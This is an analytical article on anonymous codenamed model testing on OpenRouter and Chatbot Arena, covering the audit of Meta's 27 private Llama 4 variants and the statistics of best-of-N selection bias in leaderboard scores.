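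Another reason for codenames is commercial secrecy, since labs do not want rivals to know what they are about to launch. In the 2025 trial that Roo Code describes, OpenRouter had 24 hours to deal with error messages and message formats that would have revealed that the model came from OpenAI. CTGT found that Ox Alpha was instructed not to reveal anything about its origin. This is a normal business interest, but most of it ends at launch, so it is a poor reason to keep hiding a model's codename once customers can buy the model. The case for secrecy is stronger when a lab abandons a model, because identifying the codename may reveal a line of research that rivals don't know about.

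### What the public loses

A lab whose model does badly under a codename can withdraw it without being publicly named. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, last updated on 14 September 2026, allows OpenRouter to withhold a lab's name if the lab asks. The lab can have its model removed at any time, with or without notice to users. The agreement does not require the lab to identify itself later, although OpenRouter's private contracts with labs may.

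The agreement also forbids users to spread "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of these models, but does not specify whether a user's own test scores count as confidential. In practice, people publish them. After Union Alpha appeared on 16 September, one tester announced that it had passed 136 of 157 tests, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*. A model's failures on OpenRouter can therefore leave some public record, because anyone can benchmark a model while it is available. On Arena, only the platform and the lab see a private test's rating.

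Labs can fairly answer that drafts are supposed to have faults. If a lab had to defend every draft in public, it might test fewer of them outside the company. This is a good reason not to publish each draft's score beside the lab's name, but a weak reason to withhold the number of drafts.

Users also have trouble judging what will happen to their data. OpenRouter states openly in its agreement that users provide their prompts in exchange for free access. The agreement offers some protection. Each listing must state whether the lab intends to train on prompts, the lab receives a scrambled identifier instead of the user's name, and OpenRouter promises to forbid the lab by contract from identifying users. Users who dislike these terms can use another model.

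But users cannot easily judge a promise about their data without knowing who made it. According to OpenRouter's page for Ox Alpha, the provider kept prompts but did not train on them, while OpenCode, a coding tool that offered the same model, advertised that the provider kept nothing. In January 2025, the US government had put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. An American company might have refused to send Zhipu its code, but during the test it had no reliable way to know that Zhipu was receiving it. GeekPark cites a developer who pointed out that a company's approval process can take longer than the test. A platform could reduce the problem by stating which country the prompts go to and whether the lab is under government restrictions, though this would make the lab easier to guess.

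The last complaint is that the mystery around a codenamed model serves as advertising. Xiaomi said on its launch page that Hunter Alpha had topped OpenRouter's daily chart for several days and passed a trillion tokens in total. Xiaomi's shares rose 5.8% when it revealed that the model was its own, according to LabIndex. The Next Web estimated that Zhipu got about a week of free publicity.

A launch under the company's own name is also advertising, and publicity does not necessarily distort a blind vote. The complaint is stronger against usage charts, where curiosity and free access can push a model to the top whatever its quality, and in cases where there is no official score to correct an early rumour. The developer Ben Davis ran Ox Alpha on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and it scored above 80%, against 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Davis warned that the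 sample was small, and if the result was eight tasks out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%. On the full benchmark, Davis found Ox Alpha roughly level with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, which it had beaten easily on the ten tasks. GeekPark reports that Ox Alpha scored about 63% in a larger community retest.

Codenames also make selective reporting easy. A lab that tests five models under codenames can claim the one that ranked first without disclosing that the other four were also its own.

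### A procedure for codenamed tests

The US standards agency NIST bans anonymous entry, but an evaluator can deal with most of these problems without a ban. Four rules would keep the lab's secret until launch and leave a usable record afterwards.

1. Before the test starts, the evaluator records which lab is behind the codename. This costs the lab little where the evaluator already deals with it directly. The lab does have to trust the evaluator not to leak its plans, so few employees should have access to the record.

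2. Each codename belongs to one variant with fixed settings. If the lab changes the model, it gets a new codename and starts again with no votes. The cost is time. On Arena a fresh start means collecting at least 1,000 more votes, and the lab can no longer repair a fault in the middle of a test and keep the votes it already has. Two codenames for one eventual release, as with GPT-4.1, are acceptable if the evaluator later lists both.

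3. On the day of release, the evaluator publishes the link on every page that mentions the codename. It gives the test dates and the result, and states whether the released model is the same variant or, like MiMo-V2-Pro, a changed one. The old entry stays up. The lab gives up the freedom to claim only its popular codenames, and a weak early score may spoil its launch. Rivals also learn how long the model was in testing.

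4. The evaluator counts the codenames that never led to a release and publishes the number for each lab when that lab next releases a model, or after a year if it releases none. Their names and scores can stay secret. Rivals will see how much a lab experiments, and a lab with good reasons for trying many variants may look worse than one that tried two. With this rule in place, the public would have learned how many variants Meta had tested on Arena when Llama 4 came out, without waiting for outside researchers to count them.

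## The private tests on Chatbot Arena before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues, who counted Meta's variants, published their audit in April 2025, a few weeks after Meta released Llama 4. There was no public count. Arena had promised to include unreleased models anonymously in the voting data it shared, but the researchers found that it had removed private tests from that data, so they had to collect the codenames from the site themselves.

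### An audit by a competitor

Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI on the leaderboard. The other five came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab.

The project began in late 2024, when Cohere noticed that Arena was showing its open-weight model Aya Expanse to users less often than rival companies' models. Cohere raised this with the organisers in November and learned from the discussions that some labs were privately testing several variants at once. Cohere, which had never run private tests, then ran its own, including the Aya-Vision experiments, to measure what a lab could gain from them. "The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses all of this.

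The Decoder pointed out that the platform practices the study criticises may put Cohere at a disadvantage. Cohere would also benefit from some of the changes recommended in the study. Both are good reasons to be careful with the study's interpretations. The counts are easier to trust, because the paper lists each traced codename with examples of the model's answers, and any lab can object to a wrong attribution. Arena's operators also had interests. They were turning the project into a company, had raised $100 million from investors by June 2025, and worked directly with the labs whose tests were in question.

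### Asking the models who they were

The audit used about 2 million battles, as Arena calls its contests between two models, to track how users' questions had changed over time. It used snapshots of the leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 public models from 42 labs, to see how many votes each model had received. To find the private tests, the researchers wrote a script that took part in 5,864 Arena battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day.

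The script began each conversation by asking "Who are you?", and sometimes also asked who had trained the model. It then asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. If the names shown after the vote included an unfamiliar codename and that model had answered "Llama, trained by Meta", the researchers attributed it to Meta. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should have had little effect on the ratings.

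Models are not reliable witnesses to their own origin, however. Several of the codenames belonged to LMArena's own experimental routers, systems that pass each question to another model, and these introduced themselves as ChatGPT or as a Google model. The researchers attributed them correctly only because they recognised the names from LMArena's research. Llama poses a particular problem because anyone can download its weights. Another company could train its own version and enter it, and the model might still name Meta as its maker. (Nvidia's two codenamed models, which were built on Llama, did name Nvidia.)

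The evidence is consistent for most of the Meta models. Of the 27 on the main leaderboard, 20 each gave at least eight answers identifying themselves as Llama or Meta's, and one of them, kronus, gave 73. The attribution of the other seven, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, relies on only 18 answers in total, though their names and nearly identical wording suggest a common maker. The count could also be too low, because the researchers failed to trace 14 codenames. One of these was anonymous-engine-1, and the similarly named anonymous-engine-2 gave answers identifying itself as Llama.

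LMArena's detailed rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputes many of the paper's claims but not the 27 variants. The lack of dispute is probably the best support for the number. Strictly, 27 is the number of codenames. Cohere had entered the same model twice under different codenames without telling Arena, and Meta could have done so too.

### Who was testing privately

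The paper's table of codenames gives these totals for the ten companies it identified:

| Lab | Main leaderboard | Additional models on the vision leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun | 1 each | 0 |

These add up to 75, although the paper's text puts the number of traced models at 64. The researchers found no private models from academic labs and traced none to Anthropic, despite its size.

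The vision figures come from only about 500 battles in March, so the script could easily have missed some models. The authors acknowledge that the main count is also limited because its three months happened to include Meta's preparations for Llama 4. Labs that were not about to launch a model may have tested much more at other times. The authors suspect that the practice began earlier, because Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it with another model on the 21st. Google could have had both models ready beforehand, since a week is hardly enough time to build a new one.

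Meta eventually took second place with one public entry, which Arena said was a version customised to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Did every lab have the same opportunity?

Singh and colleagues describe private testing of multiple variants as an "unstated policy" that favoured a few labs. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024.

LMArena is right about private testing itself, since the LMSYS policy already allowed anonymous tests, early withdrawal and private results. The software developer Willison (2024) quoted the part about anonymous testing in a blog post on 30 April 2024, a year before the audit. But the policy did not mention testing several variants of one model, so a lab reading it would not have learned that it could try 27 and release one. LMArena effectively conceded this when it promised to make the permission explicit, and its *Chatbot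 Arena Policy* did so in mid-2025.

LMArena also said that any lab could submit as many variants as it liked, as long as the site had capacity, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more. As an example, it said it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had tested for xAI or OpenAI.

The audit's counts also put Cohere ahead of those two companies, and Anthropic's absence suggests that labs differed in how much they wanted private tests. But Cohere is a poor example of equal access. It learned about the practice by asking why its model was getting so few battles, and it ran its nine tests partly to study the practice, so they don't show what other small labs knew.

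Singh and colleagues have a similar gap in their argument. They infer from the lack of academic entries that only certain labs knew they could submit multiple variants. But university groups release fewer models and have less commercial reason to hide them. They also report no case of a lab asking for several private tests and being turned down. LMArena pointed to no announcement telling every lab about the option. Correspondence between Arena and the labs could settle the matter, but neither side published any.

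LMArena's rebuttal is weakest on selective reporting. It first responded on social media, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison (2025) objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this misses the point, because a lab can test dozens of models and then release the one with the highest score. LMArena later argued that the resulting advantage is small and disappears as new votes arrive, and that a good benchmark should help labs find their best model. That is a reasonable defence of testing many variants, but not a reason to hide how many were tested. Willison wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores.

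### Who received the users' questions

Private tests also give a lab data. Every battle sends a user's question to two models, and a lab that hosts its own model receives all the questions sent to that model. A lab whose model runs on another company's service has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample, which at the time was 20% of the battles involving the lab's models.

Singh and colleagues estimated each lab's share of the data from the number of battles its models had fought. OpenAI received the most, 20.4%, followed by Google with 19.2%. Proprietary models received 61.4% in total. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, whose weights are public but whose licences carry restrictions, and 8.9% went to 41 models with fully open licences. These figures estimate how much data labs could collect and do not show what they kept or used for training.

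LMArena objected that the paper had left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and so put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only models with fully open licences. The paper now lists these separately from other open models, and the two groups together come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena's larger figure for the open share also doesn't rebut the complaint about concentration. It counts Meta's models as open, so the share can be high while most of the data goes to a few large companies. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit labs.

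Part of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. In the researchers' sample, the most frequently shown OpenAI and Google models appeared in 34% of battles on their busiest days, while the highest rate for the Allen Institute was about 3%. These single-day rates are imprecise. OpenAI's comes from 34 of 100 sampled battles on 28 February 2025, so its 95% interval runs from about 25% to 44%. Using each lab's highest daily rate also introduces selection bias, because the highest rate in a small sample partly reflects chance, and a lab with many models has more opportunities to record a high one.

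Still, chance could not produce a tenfold difference, and LMArena did not deny that it favours some models. It said it shows new models more often so that their ratings settle quickly, and the best models more often because users want to talk to them. Both practices are sensible for a popular website, but they give the most data to labs with strong models and frequent releases, and each private variant counts as a new model. In Cohere's experiment, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

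### Does training on Arena data help?

To test how much such data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), each on the same number of examples, about 166,000. Arena conversations made up 0% of the examples for the first version, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

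The researchers then tested all three on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the "112%" gain in the paper's summary), while performance on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell slightly. "The Leaderboard Illusion" concluded that training on Arena data improves performance specifically on Arena and does little for a model's general ability.

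LMArena replied that ArenaHard, which uses fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human votes, is not Arena. This is a fair objection to treating the 112% as a gain on the leaderboard, although Singh and colleagues did name ArenaHard when they gave the figure. They defended using ArenaHard by noting that its scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation is across a range of models, and a model trained specifically on Arena's questions might improve more on one test than on the other.

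The MMLU result is also weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. A model could become much better at answering people's questions without improving on a multiple-choice exam. To show that the gains were specific to Arena, the researchers would have needed to test the models on conversations from outside Arena, with people judging the responses. They trained only one model on each mixture, and they had no direct evidence that any lab had trained on Arena data to raise its rank.

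There is better evidence that one month's prompts help predict the next month's. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. LMArena later wrote that around 70% of each month's prompts are new, so labs cannot prepare their models for what they will face. If about 30% are not new, a lab with a large collection of old prompts has some advantage. It is unknown how many rating points that would add on the live site.

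### Models that stopped getting votes

Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. They called these models "silently deprecated", counting any that averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025.

The two groups must overlap, since 47 and 205 add up to more than 243. If all 47 listed models were among the 205, then 158 models dropped out without public notice. The number cannot be above 196, because only 196 models were missing from the list. The official list therefore left out most of the inactive models. Arena may not have decided to remove each of them, though. According to the paper, limited votes and extra exposure for new models can push older ones out without such a decision.

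"The Leaderboard Illusion" also argues that retiring models hurts open ones more. Most models of every kind were retired or inactive, but the share was higher for open-weight models (about 88%) and fully open ones (89%) than for proprietary ones (80%).

When a model stops receiving votes, its rating can become outdated because users' questions change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that is good at Russian but stopped receiving votes in 2023 keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four imaginary models, the researchers changed the mix of tasks halfway through and removed one model at the same time. The final ranking was completely different from the ranking when all four continued. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but it does not measure how badly Arena's real rankings are affected,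 because the researchers chose the win rates themselves.

LMArena did not dispute the figure of 205. It promised to mark retired models clearly, and since 15 June 2025 its policy has been to record them in a public list.

### Five recommendations

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to make five changes:

1. Publish the score of every variant permanently, with no option to withdraw it.
2. Set a public limit on private variants for each lab, such as three at a time.
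3. Retire models at equal rates across the proprietary, open-weight and fully open groups, for example the lowest-scoring 30% of each.
4. Choose pairs of models for battles according to which votes would reduce uncertainty the most, a method Arena's own researchers had proposed in 2024.
5. Publish a complete list of the models removed from the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also called for labs to disclose how many private variants they had tested before a launch. It accepted that labs have valid reasons to test models anonymously before release, and did not ask Arena to ban private tests.

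The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. In that version's abstract, Singh and colleagues kept the main figures, including the 27 variants, the data shares and the 112% gain on ArenaHard, but replaced Meta's name with "one provider" and Google's and OpenAI's with "the top two providers".

### Private testing since the audit

In spring 2025, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests across all labs, alongside more than 400 public models. Arena had begun working with labs on such tests in March 2024, so the average was a little over 20 a month. The audit had found 89 codenames in three months, including 14 it could not trace, or about 30 a month. Without Meta's 43, the rate would have been about 15. The early months of 2025 therefore look unusually busy, and Meta accounts for most of the excess. The total also shows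 that private testing was a routine part of Arena's work and extended well beyond Llama 4.

LMArena did not break the 300 down by lab and appears not to have given a newer total. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, still allows labs to test multiple variants. Neither that version nor a later one requires Arena to publish how many variants each lab has tested. Both versions require every battle to include at least one public model and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models, so unreleased models can appear in up to 80% of battles. Arena does not say in the policy how close it comes to that limit.

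Outsiders could repeat the 2025 method to find out, but labs can make this harder by training or instructing their models not to reveal who made them. In early 2025, Amazon's codenamed model raspberry already withheld its identity most of the time. It named Amazon in only three answers, and without them the researchers would have counted it as untraced.

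## Calculating how far repeated private tests raise a score

The public has never seen the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so outsiders cannot check how much the private tests helped. They can still use probability theory to calculate what a lab gains on average when it tests N variants and publishes only the highest score, a practice known as best-of-N selection. The gain depends on how many variants the lab tests, how noisy each score is and how much the variants really differ.

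### Equally good variants

If a lab tests two variants that would both be rated 1200 with unlimited Arena votes, and each score has a standard error σ of 10 points, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √2 × 10, or 14.1 points. For normally distributed errors, the average size of the gap is 0.80 times that, or 11.3 points. The higher score is half a gap above the pair's midpoint, which is 1200 on average. A lab that publishes the higher score will therefore report about 1205.6 on average, with the extra 5.6 points (0.56σ) due entirely to luck.

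With more variants, the best score stays below some value *x* only if every score does. If one score stays below *x* with probability F(*x*), then N independent scores all do so with probability F(*x*)^N. For 27 variants, this equals one half when F(*x*) is 0.975, which a normal distribution reaches 1.95 standard errors above the truth. That is the median of the best score. The average is slightly higher, at 2.00 standard errors, because a few very lucky scores pull it up. Writing e(N) for this multiple,

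$$\text{average excess over the truth} = e(N)\,\sigma$$

To apply this to Arena we need σ. Singh and colleagues derive it for a model that meets evenly matched opponents. On the natural-log scale of the Bradley–Terry model, *n* such votes give a rating with a standard error of 2/√*n*. One unit on that scale is 400/ln 10, or 173.7 Arena points, so

$$\sigma \approx \frac{347.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The formula fits the intervals on Arena's own board quite well. For the model with 4,273 votes and an interval of ±10, it gives a standard error of 5.3, while the interval implies 5.1.

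| Equally good variants | e(N) | Average luck in the best score, 1,000 votes each | Average luck, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The expected gain from luck grows slowly with the number of variants. Going from 27 to 54 adds less than 0.3σ, and even 1,000 variants would bring e(N) only to 3.24. Most of the gain comes from the first ten or so. The number of votes matters much more to an evaluator that wants to limit the effect, because quadrupling the votes halves it.

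A model rated 13 points above another wins 51.9% of their contests instead of 50%, which a user would hardly notice. But models near the top of the board are often less than 13 points apart, so a difference of that size can easily change which one newspapers call the best.

### Variants that really differ

A lab's variants are seldom equally good. Suppose their true ratings vary around an average with a standard deviation of τ. The scores then vary for two reasons, and their total spread is √(τ²+σ²). The highest score exceeds the family's average by

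$$e(N)\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Part of this gain is real, because a variant with a high score probably is better than its siblings. The luck accounts for a share σ²/(τ²+σ²), the same as its share of the variance, so the published score exceeds the chosen variant's true rating by

$$\frac{e(N)\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

With 27 variants and both τ and σ equal to 10 points, the total spread is 14.1 points and the gain is about 28 points. Half of that gain is luck, and the other half is a real improvement over releasing a variant at random.

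*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) makes the same split for AI systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the best, and notes that animal breeders have long used it. A farmer who breeds from the heaviest animals gets heavier offspring, but the offspring inherit only part of the extra weight. The rest came from good feeding or chance.

As the true differences between variants grow, the lab's total gain rises but the part due to luck falls. If the 27 variants had been identical, the total gain would have been at its smallest, but luck would have contributed 20 points instead of 14, making the score the most misleading.

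Selection can also put two labs in the wrong order. Suppose lab A has 27 variants with an average true rating of 1200, again with τ and σ at 10, and lab B enters a single model with a true rating of 1220. On average, A's published score will be 1228 and that model's true rating will be 1214. Readers will see A ahead by 8 points when B's model is better by 6. Selection still gives A a model 14 points better than its average variant, but the published score shows a gain of 28.

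Selection can inflate a score even when a lab tests only one variant. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives an example in which a system tests one harmful change and accepts it only if it measures as an improvement. For a similar case on Arena, suppose a lab's current model has a well-established rating of 1300 and its new model has a true rating of 1290, measured with a standard error of 10. The lab will publish the new model's score only if it exceeds 1300. That happens about one time in six, and when it does, the score is too high by 15 points on average, about as much as with the best of ten equal variants. An outsider who knew that the lab had tested only one variant would wrongly conclude that no selection had taken place.

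### How large is the effect on Arena?

Singh and colleagues and Arena's operators disagreed sharply about this in 2025. Most of the disagreement disappears once luck and real differences are separated.

The researchers simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants rose to 50. In the summary of findings, the gain is about 100 points from 10 variants, but in the simulation section and appendix it is about 50 points from 20. The same simulation cannot produce both results, because the best of 20 variants should score higher than the best of 10. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier draft, since the operators' technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, responds to a claim of 100 points from 20 variants.

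A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a total spread of 100/1.54, or 65 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires 50/1.87, or 27 points. With 3,000 votes, luck contributes a standard error of only about 6 points, so nearly all the spread must come from real differences between variants. Luck would account for only 1 to 3 points of the gain in either case.

The operators object in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the researchers chose this spread, so the result reflects their choice rather than measurements from Arena. This objection is sound. They also object that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley–Terry model. The current paper describes simulated battles and Bradley–Terry ratings, but using them makes little difference as long as the researchers set the true spread by hand.

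LMArena ran its own simulation with identical submissions, starting from real Arena data, and reported a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Dividing that gain by 2.25, the value of e(N) for 50 variants, gives a standard error of 4.9. The formula gives a slightly higher standard error of 6.3, and so a gain of 14 points. For the same case, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points in their appendix. Their figure is too high because they replace e(N) with √(2 ln N), which is a good approximation only for very large N and gives 2.80 for 50 variants. So for equally good variants, LMArena's estimate and theirs differ by only about 7 points, and correcting the approximation removes half of that difference.

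The remaining disagreement is over what to call bias. Singh and colleagues prove that the best of several scores is higher on average than a typical score, which is true whether the scores differ through luck or through quality. In their appendix they call the whole gain bias, and conclude that it would remain even with unlimited votes. Their example has 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each. By the formulas above, the gain is about 47 points, of which 4 come from luck and 43 from the model that the lab would release being better than the average variant.

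LMArena argues in its defence that a good benchmark helps labs find their best model, and this holds for the part of the gain that the model can repeat. A lab that builds 50 variants and releases the one that people like best has served its users, and that part of the score doesn't deceive readers. A more worrying possibility is that the winning variant is better only at pleasing Arena's voters. The formula cannot detect this, since it counts anything that those voters reliably prefer as quality.

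But LMArena goes too far when it says that any non-trivial boost must come from substantial improvements to the model. By its own estimate, the best of 50 identical models would gain 11 points, which can change the order at the top. That estimate is also based on 3,000 votes for each variant. With Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the gain would be about 25 points.

### The Aya-Vision experiments

Cohere's experiments are the only published test of these ideas on the live site. In the first, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069. Their confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 11 points each. The standard error of the difference is √(11² + 10.7²), or 15.3, so the 17-point gap is 1.1 standard errors. Identical models would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

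LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the intervals and that the overlap between them showed ordinary statistical noise. The current version of the paper includes the intervals. The objection is a good answer to anyone who thinks Arena treated the two copies differently, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selection, because picking the best of several scores raises the result even when the scores differ only by noise.

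For the second experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere had considered both strong enough to release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Their standard errors are about 10.5 and 13.8, so the standard error of the difference is about 17.3, and the 38-point gap is 2.2 times that. If the two variants were equally strong, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. Their 95% intervals still overlap slightly, which shows why overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ.

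This suggests that variants of one model can differ enough to matter on Arena, but the 95% interval for the true difference is very wide, from about 4 to 72 points. A rough estimate of τ from this one pair is 24 points, close to the value needed in the 50-point simulation, but a single pair could easily be unrepresentative. The researchers also describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those obtained. If these scores were the highest and lowest of several readings, the evidence for a real difference is weaker than 2.2 standard errors suggests.

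A better estimate would require the scores of many variants from one lab. Arena has these for every lab that has tested several variants, and could publish the typical spread in scores without naming the labs.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They attribute this to voters judging near-copies on the few details that differ. A lab that compares a new version directly with its old one may therefore see a clearer preference than the gap in ratings implies. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this effect, the order of the leaderboard barely changed, so it is a minor problem for the estimates above.

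### What fresh votes remove

Fresh votes are those that Arena collects after the lab has chosen its model. The lab could not have chosen the model for doing well in them, so they contain no selection bias, which is the luck that inflates a score when a lab picks a model because it scored high.

If Arena keeps the old votes, the new rating is roughly an average of the two sets, weighted by the number of votes. The share of the original bias that remains is

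$$\frac{\text{old votes}}{\text{old votes} + \text{fresh votes}}$$

Suppose a lab picks the best of 27 equally good variants after 3,000 votes each, so that its score starts about 13 points too high. After 2,000 more votes, 60% of the bias is left, or about 8 points. After 9,000, 25% is left, and after 27,000, 10% is left, or just over 1 point. LMArena is therefore right that the bias approaches zero for a popular model that stays on the site. But many models hardly appear in battles after their first few months, and a model that soon stops getting votes keeps much of its initial bias.

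A model gets most of its publicity at launch, so its first public score matters too. Until 2025, LMArena announced the score of a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from the private test. The first public score could therefore be based entirely on private-test votes. At 2,000 votes the standard error is 7.8 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally strong variants would have started almost 16 points too high.

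In response to the audit, LMArena promised that if a lab had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark such scores as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. This warning is useful, but it would not cover a lab that tested exactly ten. With 2,000 votes each, the best of ten equal variants gains 12 points on average, about three-quarters of the gain from 27. If LMArena keeps the old votes, a model that started with 2,000 of them will still have half of its gain from selection when it reaches 2,000 fresh votes and the label is removed.

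Arena could instead drop the old votes and calculate the public rating from fresh ones only, which would remove all the selection bias at once but make the score less precise. In the example with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 fresh ones, the standard error would be 7.8 points without the old votes and 4.9 with them. For a lab that tested two variants, dropping the old votes would be wasteful, since keeping them would leave a bias of only about 2 points after 2,000 fresh votes. The case for dropping them is much stronger with 27 variants. Arena could also show both ratings, so readers could see how far the model's rating fell after its launch.

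Fresh votes remove only the part of a score that came from luck. If the lab chose a better variant, its advantage will also appear in the fresh votes, so a score that holds steady after launch is good evidence that the lab chose well.

### Benchmarks with fixed questions

A benchmark with a fixed set of questions has no ready supply of new votes to correct a score raised by luck. Running the chosen model again averages out the randomness in its answers, but the questions may also happen to suit that model, and they are the same in every run.

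Fixed questions have one advantage. On Arena, different voters judge each variant, so one variant's luck is nearly independent of another's. On a benchmark, all the variants answer the same questions. If the set happens to suit the whole family, every score goes up together, and picking the highest one gains nothing from this shared luck. When the errors of every pair of variants have a correlation ρ, the average luck from selection among equal variants becomes

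$$e(N)\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

When 27 variants each pass about 70% of 500 questions, each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best score would be about 4.1 points too high. The excess would fall to 3.0 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.46, and to 1.3 points if the correlation were 0.90.

Those two correlations come from *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026). Yang and Chen trained five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for the plain average of the benchmark scores, which leaderboards often use to rank models.

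The difference comes from the sizes of the benchmarks. MMLU has 14,042 questions and GSM8K has 1,319. MMLU therefore dominates a pooled count, and the variants nearly always agreed on its questions, with a correlation of 0.94. A plain average weights the two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, GSM8K, is much noisier. It accounted for 91% of the variance in the average score, and the variants' correlation on it was 0.40. Weighting the two correlations by their shares of the variance gives about 0.45, close to the measured figure.

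Even this result depends on how one assumes a rebuilt benchmark would differ from the original. Yang and Chen got a correlation of 0.46 by redrawing individual questions. When they redrew MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, so that a new version might have more law and less chemistry, the correlation rose to 0.92. Both answers are legitimate, so anyone who quotes a correction for hidden variants has to state which score it applies to and what they assumed about the questions.

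The training method also matters. Variants that Yang and Chen trained on example answers had typical correlations between 0.42 and 0.58 for the average score. Variants of a larger Qwen model that they trained on people's preferences between answers, a common last step in making a chatbot, had a typical correlation of 0.81. Large labs have not published such figures for their own variants, and small open models may be a poor guide to those variants.

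### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

Outsiders don't know how many variants a lab tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. They borrowed the idea from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who asked in 1979 how many unpublished failures in researchers' file drawers it would take to overturn a published finding.

The researchers divide the lead of one lab's model over a competitor's by the standard error of that lead. Without selection, a lead of 1.645 standard errors is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. The researchers then suppose that the lab secretly tested *k* variants, none of them truly better than the competitor. The best variant is most likely to look better when all *k* are exactly as good as the competitor, so the researchers use this worst case. The new threshold is the lead that the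 best of the *k* would reach by luck 5% of the time.

The thresholds below are for 27 hidden variants. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the competitor, which is what Yang and Chen typically found between models from different makers.

| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
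| No assumption | 2.90 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |

The first row is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 27 and is safe however the variants are related. The other rows show how much a reader gains by assuming the variants are alike. That assumption must hold even for the least similar pair, because one unusual variant among 26 near-copies gives the lab another real chance at a lucky score.

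Yang and Chen also reverse the calculation to produce what they call a sensitivity curve. For a given lead, it shows the largest number of hidden variants that would leave the lead significant at each assumed level of correlation. They applied it to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired board from the company Hugging Face that ranked open models on six benchmarks. Its top model led a competitor by 2.61 standard errors. That lead would remain significant with up to 17 hidden variants if the variants' correlations were at least 0.56. With 27 hidden variants, the correlations would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other quantities the method estimates. The curve does not show how many variants the model's makers actually tried.

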